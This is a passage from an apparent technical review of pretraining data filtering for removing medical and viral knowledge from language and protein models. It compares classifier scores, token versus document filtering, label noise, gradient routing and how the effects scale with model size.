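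Rathi and Radford also took their web test documents from FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational web pages they trained the models on. A classifier that did well on the test was therefore likely to do well on the training corpus. With Anthropic's synthetic documents, a good test result did not guarantee this.

The classifiers' scores and the filtering outcomes may agree partly because both depend on the same labelling procedure. The procedure that labelled tokens for the classifiers also removed unrelated tokens from the medical text used to evaluate the models. If it systematically mislabelled some kind of token, a classifier that copied the mistake would have scored higher on the classifier test, and the model evaluation would have been less likely to expose the mistake.

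The result also holds only among filters that remove the same unit of text. The document classifier had an F1 of 0.941, compared with 0.894 for the best token classifier, but removing tokens worked better than removing documents. The two scores are for different tasks, and labelling a whole document as medical or not is arguably easier than labelling individual tokens.

Even a perfectly accurate classifier may not be a perfect filter. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifiers detect medical knowledge, while the aim is to remove whatever makes a model better at medicine. Some text may help without containing any medical knowledge, and the classifier could let it through.

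### Evidence from quality filtering

Developers have much more experience with classifiers that select good web pages for training, and there too a better score does not always mean a better model. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper behind the DCLM corpus, compared several quality filters on the same pool of text. Each filter kept roughly the top 15%, and the researchers trained a model of about a billion parameters on each selection. A filter's agreement with human judgements of quality did not correlate with the resulting model's performance.

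Even with the corpus and the amount kept roughly constant, as they were here, a classifier's score is informative only if the labels capture what affects the model. People may be poor judges of which web pages help a language model. This problem should be smaller for hazardous knowledge, because a page that explains a fact is an obvious place for a model to learn it.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) offers a partial explanation. The classifiers it examines learn to recognise text that resembles a high-quality set. Filtering with them improved models, but not because the remaining text was closer to that set. In some cases, models trained on filtered text beat models trained on the high-quality set itself. Much of the benefit seems to come from removing bad text, so a classifier's score for recognising good text is only partly relevant to how well it filters.

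*Data Filtering Networks* (2023) found a similar mismatch in image models used to select training data. The models' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, did not correlate with their usefulness as filters. Mixing a little unfiltered data into a filter's own training set made it a worse filter immediately, while its ImageNet accuracy declined only gradually.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has a more encouraging result. It compares two public quality classifiers with two that the company trained. Two of its three tests use AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen good page above a randomly chosen bad one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

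| Classifier | AUC on ordinary web pages | AUC on hand-picked difficult pages |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM | 0.595 | 0.648 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.664 | 0.517 |
| Reflection AI, FastText | 0.850 | 0.746 |
| Reflection AI, in-house | 0.949 | 0.913 |

The two public classifiers rank in opposite orders on the two tests, so a developer's choice between them would depend on which test they used. The in-house classifier scores far higher than both public classifiers on each test, and it also led to better training results. With the corpus and the schedule for repeating good pages held fixed, models trained on the DCLM classifier's selection would have needed about 1.35 times as much compute to match those trained on the in-house classifier's selection. Reflection AI still treats training runs as the main test, and warns that agreement with human judgements does not necessarily predict training results.

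### When to rely on the score

F1 is most useful for choosing between classifiers that will filter the same corpus, flag the same share of it and remove the same unit of text, provided the test documents come from that corpus. Even then, only a clear difference in F1 is meaningful. When Rathi and Radford added medical papers to the pretraining data of one classifier's underlying model, its F1 rose from 0.830 to 0.834 on one test set and fell from 0.880 to 0.877 on the other.

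To compare two filters that remove different amounts of text, a developer needs to know recall and the false positive rate separately, measured at the threshold they will use. Recall is harder to measure. If 0.5% of documents are hazardous, someone has to label about 20,000 random documents to find 100 hazardous ones, which helps explain why researchers use synthetic documents or pages flagged by a blocklist instead.

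A large language model could label 20,000 documents at modest cost, even if running it on the whole corpus would be too expensive. But Anthropic's prompted classifier was also a large language model, and it seems to have misclassified many real documents. People would need to check a good number of the labels, especially the "harmless" ones.

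## Does it matter what unit is removed, and how much do mistakes cost?

Removing individual tokens worked better than removing whole documents in the most thorough comparison so far, which Rathi and Radford ran on medical text. Labelling mistakes can weaken a filter a lot. Missing target text seems to do more damage than accidentally removing harmless text, although few experiments separate the two effects.

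### Why a document is a coarse unit

Language models can learn from short fragments of text. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English web pages, which picked up basic French from short French phrases on some of those pages.

Medicine is scattered through web pages in much the same way. In FineWeb-Edu, the corpus that Rathi and Radford filtered, about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. In another 37%, more than a tenth of the tokens were medical, which leaves about 40% with some medical tokens but no more than a tenth. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and half of the tokens in those were medical. A document filter like this therefore discards about as much non-medical text as medical text, and still misses the medical text in the documents it doesn't flag.

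This explains why the document classifier was the weaker filter despite its higher F1 (0.941 against 0.894). Its precision on individual tokens would be about 50%, so even if it caught every medical token, its token-level F1 would be only 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67.

### How to label a token

A language model can easily label documents, but labelling millions of individual words is harder, partly because the right label for each word depends on the words around it. Rathi and Radford took their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a language model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at each token. Many features correspond to a recognisable topic, so the active ones give a rough description of the token.

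They used an existing sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, built for Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. One Claude model wrote a description of each feature, and another picked out the medical ones. After Rathi and Radford discarded features with unreliable descriptions, 600 were left. The labelling then took two steps:

1. A token counts as medical if at least two of the 600 features are far more active on it than usual (four standard deviations above the mean).
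2. A token next to a medical one also counts as medical if any of the 600 features is active on it at all. This step repeats until no more labels change.

The second step is there to catch whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", instead of just the word "catheter".

Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they labelled a sample this way and trained a much smaller classifier on it. The classifier reads the text in both directions, because sometimes only the words that follow show whether "virus" means an illness or a computer program.

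They also had to decide what counts as medicine. Their definition mostly follows the medical exams they later gave the models. It includes symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology, but excludes psychiatry, public health, and pregnancy and childcare. Another team could reasonably choose a different definition. If it included public health, its filter would remove more text and might well reduce biology performance by a different amount, even with an equally good classifier.

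### Dropping, masking and replacing

Suppose a page about a town's museums contains the sentence "Upstairs, visitors can see how surgeons inserted a catheter in 1900." The three kinds of filter treat it differently:

- **Document filtering** gives the whole page one score. If the score is above the threshold, the page goes, including the opening hours. If it is below, the model trains on every word, including the part about the catheter.
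- **Loss masking** keeps the page, and the model predicts each token as usual. The training program then ignores the loss on "inserted a catheter", so those predictions don't change the weights. But the model still reads the phrase when it predicts "in 1900", and may learn a little about catheters that way.
- **Token removal** replaces each flagged token with a placeholder and ignores the loss there too. The model never sees the word "catheter", but it has to predict "in 1900" after a gap.

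To compare document filtering with token filtering, Rathi and Radford varied each classifier's threshold so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, then trained a 521-million-parameter model on each filtered dataset. At the same loss on medical text, the token-filtered models consistently had a lower loss on biology papers. This is stronger evidence than a comparison at a single threshold, where one filter might look better just because it removes more.

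For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the compute slowdown on medicine was a factor of about 7,000 for token removal and about 30 for document filtering. Both figures were lower for smaller models. They calculated the slowdowns by plotting loss against compute for a series of unfiltered models and reading off how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered model's loss.

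The 7,000 figure is probably less precise than the 30 figure. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on proportionally more text, so compute grows roughly with the square of model size. On that basis, the document-filtered model matches an unfiltered model of about 330 million parameters, which is well inside the range they trained. The token-filtered model matches one of about 22 million, but the smallest model in their main series had 61 million. The 7,000 figure therefore seems to come from extrapolating the curve below that size, though the gap between the two methods is still very large.

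Loss is also a slightly unfair measure of loss masking, which acts directly on the loss for medical tokens, so Rathi and Radford also tested their largest models on questions. Both the document-filtered and token-filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on one of these sets and on MMLU's medical questions, and about equally well on the retained subjects. A more than 200-fold difference in compute slowdown can look quite small on a multiple-choice test.

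The difference was clearer in free-form answers. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, token filtering made answers to common medical questions at least ten times less likely to be correct, while document filtering had a milder effect. One question asked how adults usually get botulism. The document-filtered model's answer mentioned undercooked food and named the wrong bacteria, while the answer from the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

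### A second comparison

*DETER* also compares the two units on the same corpus, with medicine as the target. Its document filter removed 20% of tokens. Its token filter, which used placeholders, removed 15% at the three smaller sizes and 20% at the largest. The table shows how much each filter raised the loss on correct answers to medical and biology questions compared with an unfiltered model, where a higher number means more lost knowledge.

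| Model size | Medicine, document filter | Medicine, token filter | Biology, document filter | Biology, token filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 2.39 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 2.47 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 2.61 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 1.03 billion | 1.27 | 3.04 | 0.44 | 1.01 |

The token filter had roughly twice the effect on medicine without removing more text, which supports Rathi and Radford. It also had roughly twice the effect on biology, so on these numbers it looks stronger but no more selective. With either filter, the loss on biology rose by between a quarter and a third as much as the loss on medicine.

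This doesn't contradict the sweep from 3% to 50%, because the table has only one document filter at each size. A document filter strict enough to match the token filter on medicine might have harmed biology performance much more. The tests also differ, since Rathi and Radford measured loss on biology papers after removing medical tokens from them, while *DETER* uses biology exam questions, some of which may need some medical knowledge.

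In these experiments, the token-filtered models also predicted general web text slightly worse than the unfiltered ones, while the document-filtered models predicted it slightly better. A likely reason is that removing whole documents frees compute for other text, while placeholders still take up space in the training data and give the model nothing to learn from. The gaps in the context may also hurt performance.

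A smaller unit isn't always better. *DETER* adds training steps that push the model away from medicine. Applying these steps only to medical tokens instead of whole documents did less harm to the model's knowledge of biology, but it left the medical knowledge easier to restore. Errors in the token labels may be part of the reason.

### Random labelling errors

To see how much mistakes matter, Rathi and Radford flipped each of their best classifier's labels, from medical to harmless or the reverse, with probability r. Before flipping, these labels agreed with the sparse-autoencoder labels on a fraction a = 0.89 of tokens.

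After flipping, a label is right in two cases. Either the classifier was right and the label stayed the same, which has probability a(1 − r), or the classifier was wrong and the flip corrected it, which has probability r(1 − a). The error rate is therefore

1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

With a = 0.89 and r = 0.1, this is 1 − 0.801 − 0.011 = 0.188, or 18.8%. With r = 0.5, it is 50%, so the labels are no better than random guesses.

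They trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each level of noise. As noise increased, the compute slowdown shrank steeply at first and then levelled off. Adding a few errors to good labels therefore made the filter much less effective, while adding more errors to bad labels changed little. One would expect this if models learn the most from the first examples of a subject, since more medical text would then make less difference once a fair amount had slipped through.

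The starting error rate of 11% is uncertain because it counts disagreements with labels that Rathi and Radford describe as noisy, so some of the classifier's "errors" may be corrections. Even with this error rate, their token filter achieved the slowdown of about 7,000-fold, so a filter can be sensitive to mistakes and still work very well with a fair number of them.

Real mistakes are also less random than coin flips. A classifier might recognise nearly all text on heart disease but miss most text on tropical parasites, leaving that subject almost intact, whereas random mistakes would let through a little of every subject. Both kinds of mistake could give the same average loss on medical text. For a dangerous subject, though, concentrated mistakes could be much worse, since an attacker may need only one part of it.

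Random flips also mix false negatives with false positives. Suppose 200 of 1,000 tokens are medical, and we start with perfect labels and flip each with probability r = 0.1. The filter then leaves about 20 medical tokens in the training data and removes about 80 harmless ones. If the filter works less well afterwards, we can't tell from this experiment how much each type of error contributed.

### Missed text and needless removals

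In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) separately tested the effect of text that a filter misses. They trained models of up to 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the text to be filtered out. Because they had translated the Spanish stories from the English ones, they knew every correct label and could leave a chosen share of the Spanish in the training data. Leaving in even a small share made the filtered model much better at predicting Spanish.

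It also matters when in training the target text slips through. In some runs, Rathi and Radford applied loss masking only from a later point in training. Starting 40% of the way through made the filter about ten times less effective. This is consistent with the results from O'Brien and colleagues' models, where most of the effect came from filtering the pretraining data.

The clearest test of both kinds of mistake comes from a different setting, in which researchers fine-tune a finished model to teach it a useful trait but not a harmful one that appears in the same examples. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) studied six pairs of traits, such as using technical terminology and giving harmful financial advice. They built on inoculation prompting, which adds to the training examples an instruction that openly asks for the harmful trait. The model tends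 to associate the trait with the instruction and shows less of it when the instruction is absent.

In their version, a small set of clean examples, which show only the useful trait, gets ordinary prompts, and all the other examples get the instruction. A person or classifier has to identify the clean examples and can make two kinds of mistakes. A false negative puts an example of the bad trait among the clean ones, and a false positive adds the instruction to a clean example that didn't need it.

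The researchers introduced each mistake on purpose, then scored from 0 to 100 how strongly the bad trait appeared under prompts that did not ask for it.

| Share of the affected group with errors | Score with false negatives | Score with false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 5% | 29.7 | 21.7 |
| 25% | 43.8 | 20.9 |
| 50% | 58.9 | 20.1 |

False negatives did far more damage than false positives. They raised the score at every rate, and at 50% they raised it for all six pairs of traits, while false positives hardly changed it. Per mistake, the difference is even larger than the table suggests, because the percentages refer to groups of different sizes. An error rate of 5% meant about 60 false negatives among the clean examples (counting repeats), but about 187 false positives among those with the instruction.

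The result for false negatives probably applies to filtering too, since in both cases the model trains on bad examples as if they were fine. The result for false positives applies less well. Dymkiewicz and colleagues kept the mislabelled clean examples in the training data with a different prompt, whereas a filter removes them. Their score also measures only the bad trait, while the main harm of a false positive in filtering is that the model loses useful knowledge. And they studied propensities, which may respond to errors differently from knowledge of facts.

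### Can a low threshold rescue a poor classifier?

If missed text does the most harm, a developer with a poor classifier could lower its threshold until it misses very little. Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 tokens are medical, and that at a very low threshold the classifier flags 99% of the medical tokens and 60% of the harmless ones. Removing the flagged tokens leaves 2 medical tokens and 320 harmless ones. The medical share falls from 20% to about 0.6%, but the developer now needs roughly three times as much raw text to train a model of the same size.

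Rathi and Radford argue that strict filtering works if the developer can train a large enough model, because large models need fewer examples to learn the harmless subjects. They tested this by masking different shares of the tokens and training models of up to 521 million parameters. With stricter filters, larger models came closer to the ideal of predicting medical text badly and other text well. But at any given size, a stricter filter also made the model worse at predicting non-medical text.

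However, they ran this test only with their best classifier, at lower and lower thresholds, and not with a poor one. A good classifier gives most medical tokens high scores, so lowering the threshold mainly flags more borderline text. A poor classifier may give some medical tokens such low scores that no practical threshold would catch them. The argument is therefore plausible for a classifier that is merely imprecise, but much less so for one that consistently misses some kinds of medical text.

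### Learning from cheap labels

Labels from a sparse autoencoder may not be available for every subject, since the features of a small open model might not distinguish, for example, dangerous virology from ordinary virology. Rathi and Radford therefore tried labels that are easier to obtain. They had Claude Sonnet 4 label sentences or whole documents as medical or not, then gave each token the label of its sentence or document. Many tokens are mislabelled this way, because medical documents contain many ordinary words.

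Token classifiers trained on document-level labels did nearly as well as those trained on the detailed labels, and the filters they produced were only slightly less effective. The gap grew somewhat with model size. A developer who can label documents can therefore build a useful token filter, which removes one of the main practical objections to filtering by token.

They also tested whether a strong classifier could learn from a weak one. They trained a classifier built on a 13-million-parameter model, had it label new text, and used those labels to train a larger classifier. The larger classifier became more accurate than the smaller one when trained on token labels, but was consistently less accurate when trained on document labels.

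Rathi and Radford don't settle why. One possible reason is that a single document supplies hundreds of token labels but only one document label, so a classifier that learns from tokens has more chances to average out its teacher's mistakes. Averaging would help with scattered mistakes but not consistent ones. If the weak classifier always mislabels a certain topic, the strong one will probably learn to do the same.

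### Gradient routing

Another response to bad labels is to train on everything, collect the unwanted knowledge in one part of the network, and delete that part afterwards. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach. A gradient determines how training adjusts each weight. Gradient routing blocks some gradients, depending on the text, so that examples of the unwanted subject mainly adjust the part that will be deleted.

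The method could help with missed examples because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Training on the labelled examples builds up knowledge of the subject in the reserved region. The model then uses that knowledge to predict unlabelled examples, so the prediction error is small and the rest of the network learns little from them. Deleting the region therefore also removes much of what the model would otherwise have learned from the unlabelled examples.

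In one demonstration, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of a model's internal activity, but other words, including "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", also became associated with that dimension.

They compared gradient routing with filtering on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They aimed to remove what the model learned from stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, about a fifth of the total. When they labelled all of these stories, filtering was the most resistant to retraining. When they labelled only some, gradient routing removed more of the target than filtering did. Gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text they routed.

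They also tried a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters, and routed just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". At first, deleting the reserved region damaged performance slightly more on ordinary web text than on biology papers of the kind used to build WMDP. After a short repair on web text and retraining on two of the biology papers, the loss was still 0.18 higher on those papers but only 0.03 higher on web text. The removal was therefore selective after these steps, but they did not train a filtered model of this size for comparison.

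Shilov and colleagues developed a version that blocks the signals more strictly. It divides the training text into three groups:

- Text that a classifier confidently labels as on target adjusts only the reserved weights.
- Text that it confidently labels as harmless passes through the model with the reserved weights switched off, so the model learns to manage without them.
- All remaining text, including any target text the classifier missed, trains the whole model as usual.

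After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. In the experiment with English and Spanish stories, the reserved weights were a small part of the network, including one of the 32 attention heads in each layer. Attention heads are components that move information between tokens.

When the researchers left 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, about 144 million tokens, their model learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%. For a filter, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model trains normally on everything the filter misses. In their largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% even with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. But their method slowed the learning of English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the finished model was about as good at English as a filtered model four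 fifths of the way through its training.

They also varied false positives and false negatives together. Gradient routing removed more of the Spanish than filtering did unless the labels covered all of it, and its advantage was greatest when the labels covered between 40% and 80%. Gradient routing also usually left the model worse at English. A developer whose classifier has very high recall therefore has less to gain from gradient routing.

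In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. The weak filter removed only articles that Wikipedia's own classifier labels as biology. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They reported the results as a compute penalty, which is how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. A negative penalty means the model did better than the unfiltered one.

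| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Culture, geography and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient routing | 99% | 38% | 5% |

These penalties correspond to compute slowdowns, the measure that Rathi and Radford use. A penalty of 95% means an unfiltered model needs only a twentieth of the compute, a slowdown of 20, and 96% is a slowdown of 25. Both are close to the slowdown of about 30 that Rathi and Radford found for document filtering, but the subjects, corpora and model sizes differed, so the agreement may be partly luck. The 99% for gradient routing is a slowdown of about 100, but rounding alone means it could be anywhere from about 67 to 200.

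Gradient routing removed the most biology and did less harm to the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. Choosing between it and the weak filter is harder, because switching from the weak filter to gradient routing would raise the penalty on biology from 95% to 99%, but also the penalty on the neighbouring subjects from 7% to 38%. Shilov and colleagues argue that their method gives the better trade-off, because it left the model worse at biology than either filter did at any given level of ability in the other subjects. That comparison is fair, but a developer who mostly cares about keeping a model good at medicine could still prefer the weak filter.

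They compared gradient routing only with filters that remove whole articles. Many of the missed examples in Wikipedia are probably passages of biology inside articles on other subjects, and a token filter could remove those as well. Comparing gradient routing directly with token filtering would show whether the more complicated training is worthwhile.

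## Do results from small models carry over to larger ones?

Most filtering experiments use models far smaller than the ones people worry about, because training a large model many times costs too much. The direction of the results seems to carry over to larger models, but the size of the effect doesn't. In three studies that trained a range of sizes, filtering had a larger effect on larger models, so a good filter can look useless when tested on a small enough model.

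### Weak baselines

Suppose an unfiltered model scores 28% on a four-option test, where guessing gives 25%. Even a perfect filter could lower that score by only three points. With 1,000 questions, each model's score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the difference between two models has a standard error of about 2 points. Researchers would often miss the drop and might conclude that the filter did nothing. If the unfiltered model scored 50%, a filter that removed only a third of the accuracy above chance would lower the score by about eight points, which researchers could easily detect.

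Researchers call this a floor effect. Rathi and Radford encountered it in early experiments, when their smaller unfiltered models did too poorly on medical question benchmarks to show whether filtering helped. They then used these benchmarks only on their largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters. Even models of that size did poorly when trained on FineWeb, a general collection of web pages, so Rathi and Radford switched to its educational subset, which contains more biomedical text. If they had kept the general collection, the same filter could easily have looked ineffective.

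Scoring relative to chance only partly solves the problem. Chen and colleagues reported a one-third reduction, but their baseline was so close to chance that this was a drop of only about three points. Dividing by the baseline's accuracy above chance doesn't make such a small drop easier to tell from noise.

### Measuring the gap in compute

Loss is more sensitive than accuracy for small models. A model that can't answer a single exam question may still have a slightly lower loss on medical text after training on some. But differences in loss are hard to interpret, because a reduction of 0.1 may take many times more compute late in training than early on.

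The compute slowdown avoids this problem by comparing the compute that filtered and unfiltered models need to reach the same loss. Rathi and Radford estimated the unfiltered figure by drawing straight lines between the models they had trained, with loss and compute both on logarithmic scales. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Compute used | Unfiltered model's loss on medical text |
|---|---|
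| 1 unit | 4.00 |
| 10 units | 3.20 |
| 100 units | 2.56 |

Suppose a filtered model uses 100 units and reaches a loss of 3.40, which lies between the first two rows. On the logarithmic scale, its distance from the first row is

(log 4.00 − log 3.40) / (log 4.00 − log 3.20) = 0.73

of the way to the second. An unfiltered model would therefore need 10^0.73, or about 5.4 units, and the slowdown is 100 / 5.4, or about 19. (Rathi and Radford's appendix defines the ratio the other way up, so a slowdown of 19 would appear there as 1/19.)

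A small change in loss has a large effect on the slowdown. If the filtered model's loss were 3.50 instead of 3.40, the slowdown would be about 25. A slowdown in the thousands can therefore correspond to a gap in loss that looks modest.

The slowdown also depends on how much compute the models used. Rathi and Radford found that loss on medical text falls more slowly with compute for filtered models than for unfiltered ones. Suppose the unfiltered loss is proportional to C^−a and the filtered loss to C^−b, where C is compute, and the two are equal at one unit of compute. The slowdown is then C^(1 − b/a). If b is half of a, the same filter has a slowdown of 10 at 100 units and 100 at 10,000 units. Rathi and Radford's slowdowns grew with model size for both token and document filters, over a roughly 900-fold range of compute. A team testing a similar filter on a smaller model should therefore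 expect a smaller slowdown than Rathi and Radford's headline figures.

Whether an effect grows with scale can depend on the unit used to measure it. In the *DETER* experiments, the document filter raised the loss on medical answers by about the same amount at all four model sizes. But a constant gap in loss can still mean a growing slowdown. On the invented curve above, a gap of 0.4 is a slowdown of about 3.4 at 10 units of compute and about 4.5 at 100 units.

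### Text models up to 5 billion parameters

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the range of model sizes. They mainly studied a form of gradient routing that stores each subject in a removable module, but they also trained filtered models for comparison. They used seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the training text from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens.

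Most of this text was educational web pages, code and general scientific papers. Four specialist collections each made up about 0.25% of it: papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, a fairly rare programming language. At each size, the filtered model trained on the general text and the virology papers but not on the other three collections.

The larger filtered models stayed close to the baseline on general text and virology but fell further behind on the subjects filtered out of their training data. Roland and colleagues suspect that when a small model gets better at predicting text on cybersecurity, it is mostly improving at language in general, which it can learn from other text. A larger model has already learned the general patterns, so more of its further improvement comes from facts and terms specific to the subject. This fits the floor effect, since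 a small model learns little about the subject that a filter could have kept out.

Roland and colleagues' measure, the compute ratio, is similar to the slowdown but not identical. They recorded the unfiltered model's loss about 100 times during training, fitted a curve, and found the point at which it matched the filtered model's final loss. A ratio of 0.65 means the unfiltered model reached that loss 65% of the way through its training. Inverting the ratio gives about 1.5, but this isn't directly comparable with Rathi and Radford's slowdown figures because the two studies used different reference curves. Rathi and Radford compared each filtered model with fully trained models of different sizes, and a small model can reach a mediocre loss with little compute. Roland and colleagues compared each filtered model with a model of the same size partway through training, which needs more compute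 to reach the same loss. The same gap in loss should therefore give a smaller slowdown by their method.

Their appendix also describes an implementation detail that could distort the comparison. Each training batch combined several smaller ones. In the baseline, these could come from different collections, but in the filtered models below 5 billion parameters, each large batch drew all its smaller ones from the same collection. To test whether this mattered, Roland and colleagues trained two unfiltered 200-million-parameter models that differed only in this respect. The one with unmixed batches had a compute ratio of 0.76 on the specialist text it was supposed to retain, which a reader unaware of the batching could have mistaken for the effect of a filter.

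This probably didn't create the trend on the removed subjects. A filtered model's training data has no text on those subjects to put into batches, and the two modular methods they tested each scored almost the same on them with either kind of batch. However, the trend depends on single training runs at 2 and 5 billion parameters, though the smaller sizes had three runs each.

### The protein experiments

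Maiwald and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds outside human language, using models trained on proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. ESM-2, a family of models from Meta, learns by filling in hidden letters, much as a language model learns by predicting words. The researchers trained 23 models with the ESM-2 architecture, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on a public database of about 50 million proteins.

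Their four nested filters removed the following:

| Filter | What it removes | Proteins removed | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 3 | Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Tier 2 | Virus families that infect animals, plants and other complex life | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Tier 1 | All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Tier 0 | All viruses and similar non-viral proteins | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

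They used the two narrower sets (pathogens on official control lists, and influenza A) only for testing. At 3 billion parameters, they trained only the unfiltered, tier-1 and tier-0 models.

Each model took three tests:

- **Language modelling** measures how well the model predicts hidden amino acids in 5,161 viral and 3,000 non-viral proteins that it hasn't seen.
- **Mutation-effect prediction** compares the model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements of what those mutations do. The score is a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. There were 31 sets of viral measurements and 186 non-viral ones.
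- **Contact prediction** tests whether a simple classifier, reading the model's internal activity, can tell which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds.

The table gives the effect of removing all viruses, and the extra loss from removing similar non-viral proteins too. (The paper's caption for these results has the sign of the loss backwards. A higher loss is worse.)

| Model size | Increase in viral loss, tier 1 | Further increase, tier 0 | Change in viral mutation score, tier 1 |
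|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.0005 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.0007 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.012 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.036 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.086 | −0.124 |

An increase of 0.173 means that the filtered model typically gives the correct amino acid about 16% less probability than the unfiltered model does. At 8 million parameters, the difference is less than 1%.

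The drop in the mutation score is statistically significant only at 650 million and 3 billion parameters. A team that stopped at 150 million could reasonably have concluded that filtering doesn't affect a model's ability to predict viral mutations. Contact prediction on viral proteins got worse starting at 150 million parameters, by 1.6 percentage points at that size, 1.7 at 650 million and 2.8 at 3 billion.

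Filtering hardly affected results on non-viral proteins. Loss changed by at most 0.008 at any size, and contact prediction improved slightly in the two largest models. The effect on viral proteins was clearest in the mutation scores. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model's score on these proteins rose by 0.196 and the tier-1 model's by only 0.071, or 36% as much. On non-viral proteins, both rose by about 0.23. The filtered models still got better at viral proteins as they grew, but missed most of the improvement that viral data would have brought.

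### Small models can hide the difference between filters

The third column of that table shows that small models can be a poor guide to choosing a filter. Moving from tier 1 to tier 0 removes another 1.9 million proteins. At 8 and 35 million parameters, this made no detectable difference to viral loss, so a developer who tested only at those sizes would reasonably have kept the extra proteins. At 3 billion parameters, removing them increased the filter's effect by about half.

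Small models can rank filters correctly when the difference between the filters is large enough. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering was more effective than document filtering at every size they trained. But finding no difference between two filters in small models is weak evidence that they will perform the same in larger ones.

Removing more data also brought diminishing returns, at least on one test. At 650 million parameters, tier 0 removed 42 times as many proteins as tier 3 but increased viral loss only about 1.6 times as much, by 0.161 instead of 0.102. On contact prediction, switching from tier 3 to tier 0 made the drop almost nine times as large, 3.6 percentage points instead of 0.4. A developer deciding how broadly to filter would therefore draw very different conclusions from these two tests.

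### One virus family dominates the average

The average effect on viral proteins depends heavily on which viruses are in the test. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, supplied only 926 of the 5,161 viral test proteins (18%). Yet at 3 billion parameters, they accounted for about 77.5% of the total increase in loss under the tier-1 filter, excluding families with fewer than 20 test proteins.

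If that share holds for the whole test set, the loss rose by about 0.75 on retroviruses and by about 0.05 on everything else. The average increase of 0.173 describes neither group well. With the same models and filter, the average increase would have been about 0.05 on a test set with no retroviruses and about 0.40 on one that was half retroviruses.

The mix of viruses in the test set also differs from that in the training data. Maiwald and colleagues sampled similar numbers of proteins from three broad groups of viruses, and fewer from the two narrowest groups. Viruses of bacteria and unclassified viruses make up about 70% of the viral training data but 28% of the test set. Weighting the groups by their share of the training data would reduce the average effect at 650 million parameters from 0.125 to at most about 0.07. Either weighting is defensible, so another team could easily have used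 the other one and reported an effect about half the size.

The floor effect helps to explain why retroviruses dominate. The unfiltered models predicted them better than any other family, so filtering could worsen those predictions more. Across families, filtering tended to do more harm where the unfiltered model had predicted well. By contrast, removing all viruses raised the loss on influenza A by just 0.008 at 650 million parameters, and the mutation score for influenza's family fell by only 0.018 even at 3 billion. The average is therefore a poor guide to how filtering affects influenza.

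The mutation test has the same problem. Retroviruses supplied 6 of the 31 sets of viral measurements, and scores on those 6 sets fell by 0.342 on average. Without them, the average fall would be about 0.07 instead of 0.124.

### How much confidence the protein results deserve

Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once. Their significance tests account only for variation among the test proteins or laboratory measurements, so a low p-value means the effect is consistent across those, but it might not recur if they retrained the models with different random starting weights. The steady increase across five model sizes makes a chance result less likely, but the exact amount of each increase is uncertain.

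They also trained for 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2 models, so their estimates of filtering's effect are probably too low. At 650 million parameters, the tier-0 filter raised viral loss by 0.058 after 25,000 steps and by 0.147 after 150,000, and the gap was still growing. Over the last 50,000 steps, the unfiltered model's loss on viral proteins fell nearly four times as much as the filtered model's. Brief training can therefore make a filter's effect look smaller than it is, even in a fairly large model.

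### From these sizes to frontier models

The three studies agree on the direction of the trend despite differing in almost everything else. Their agreement is more convincing because they scaled their models differently. Both Rathi and Radford (in one study) and Roland and colleagues (in another) gave larger models more training text, so their larger baselines also saw more target text. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same 315 billion tokens, so their trend must come from model size alone, unless it is due to chance. One study filtered text with a classifier, while the others used labels from the source or species.

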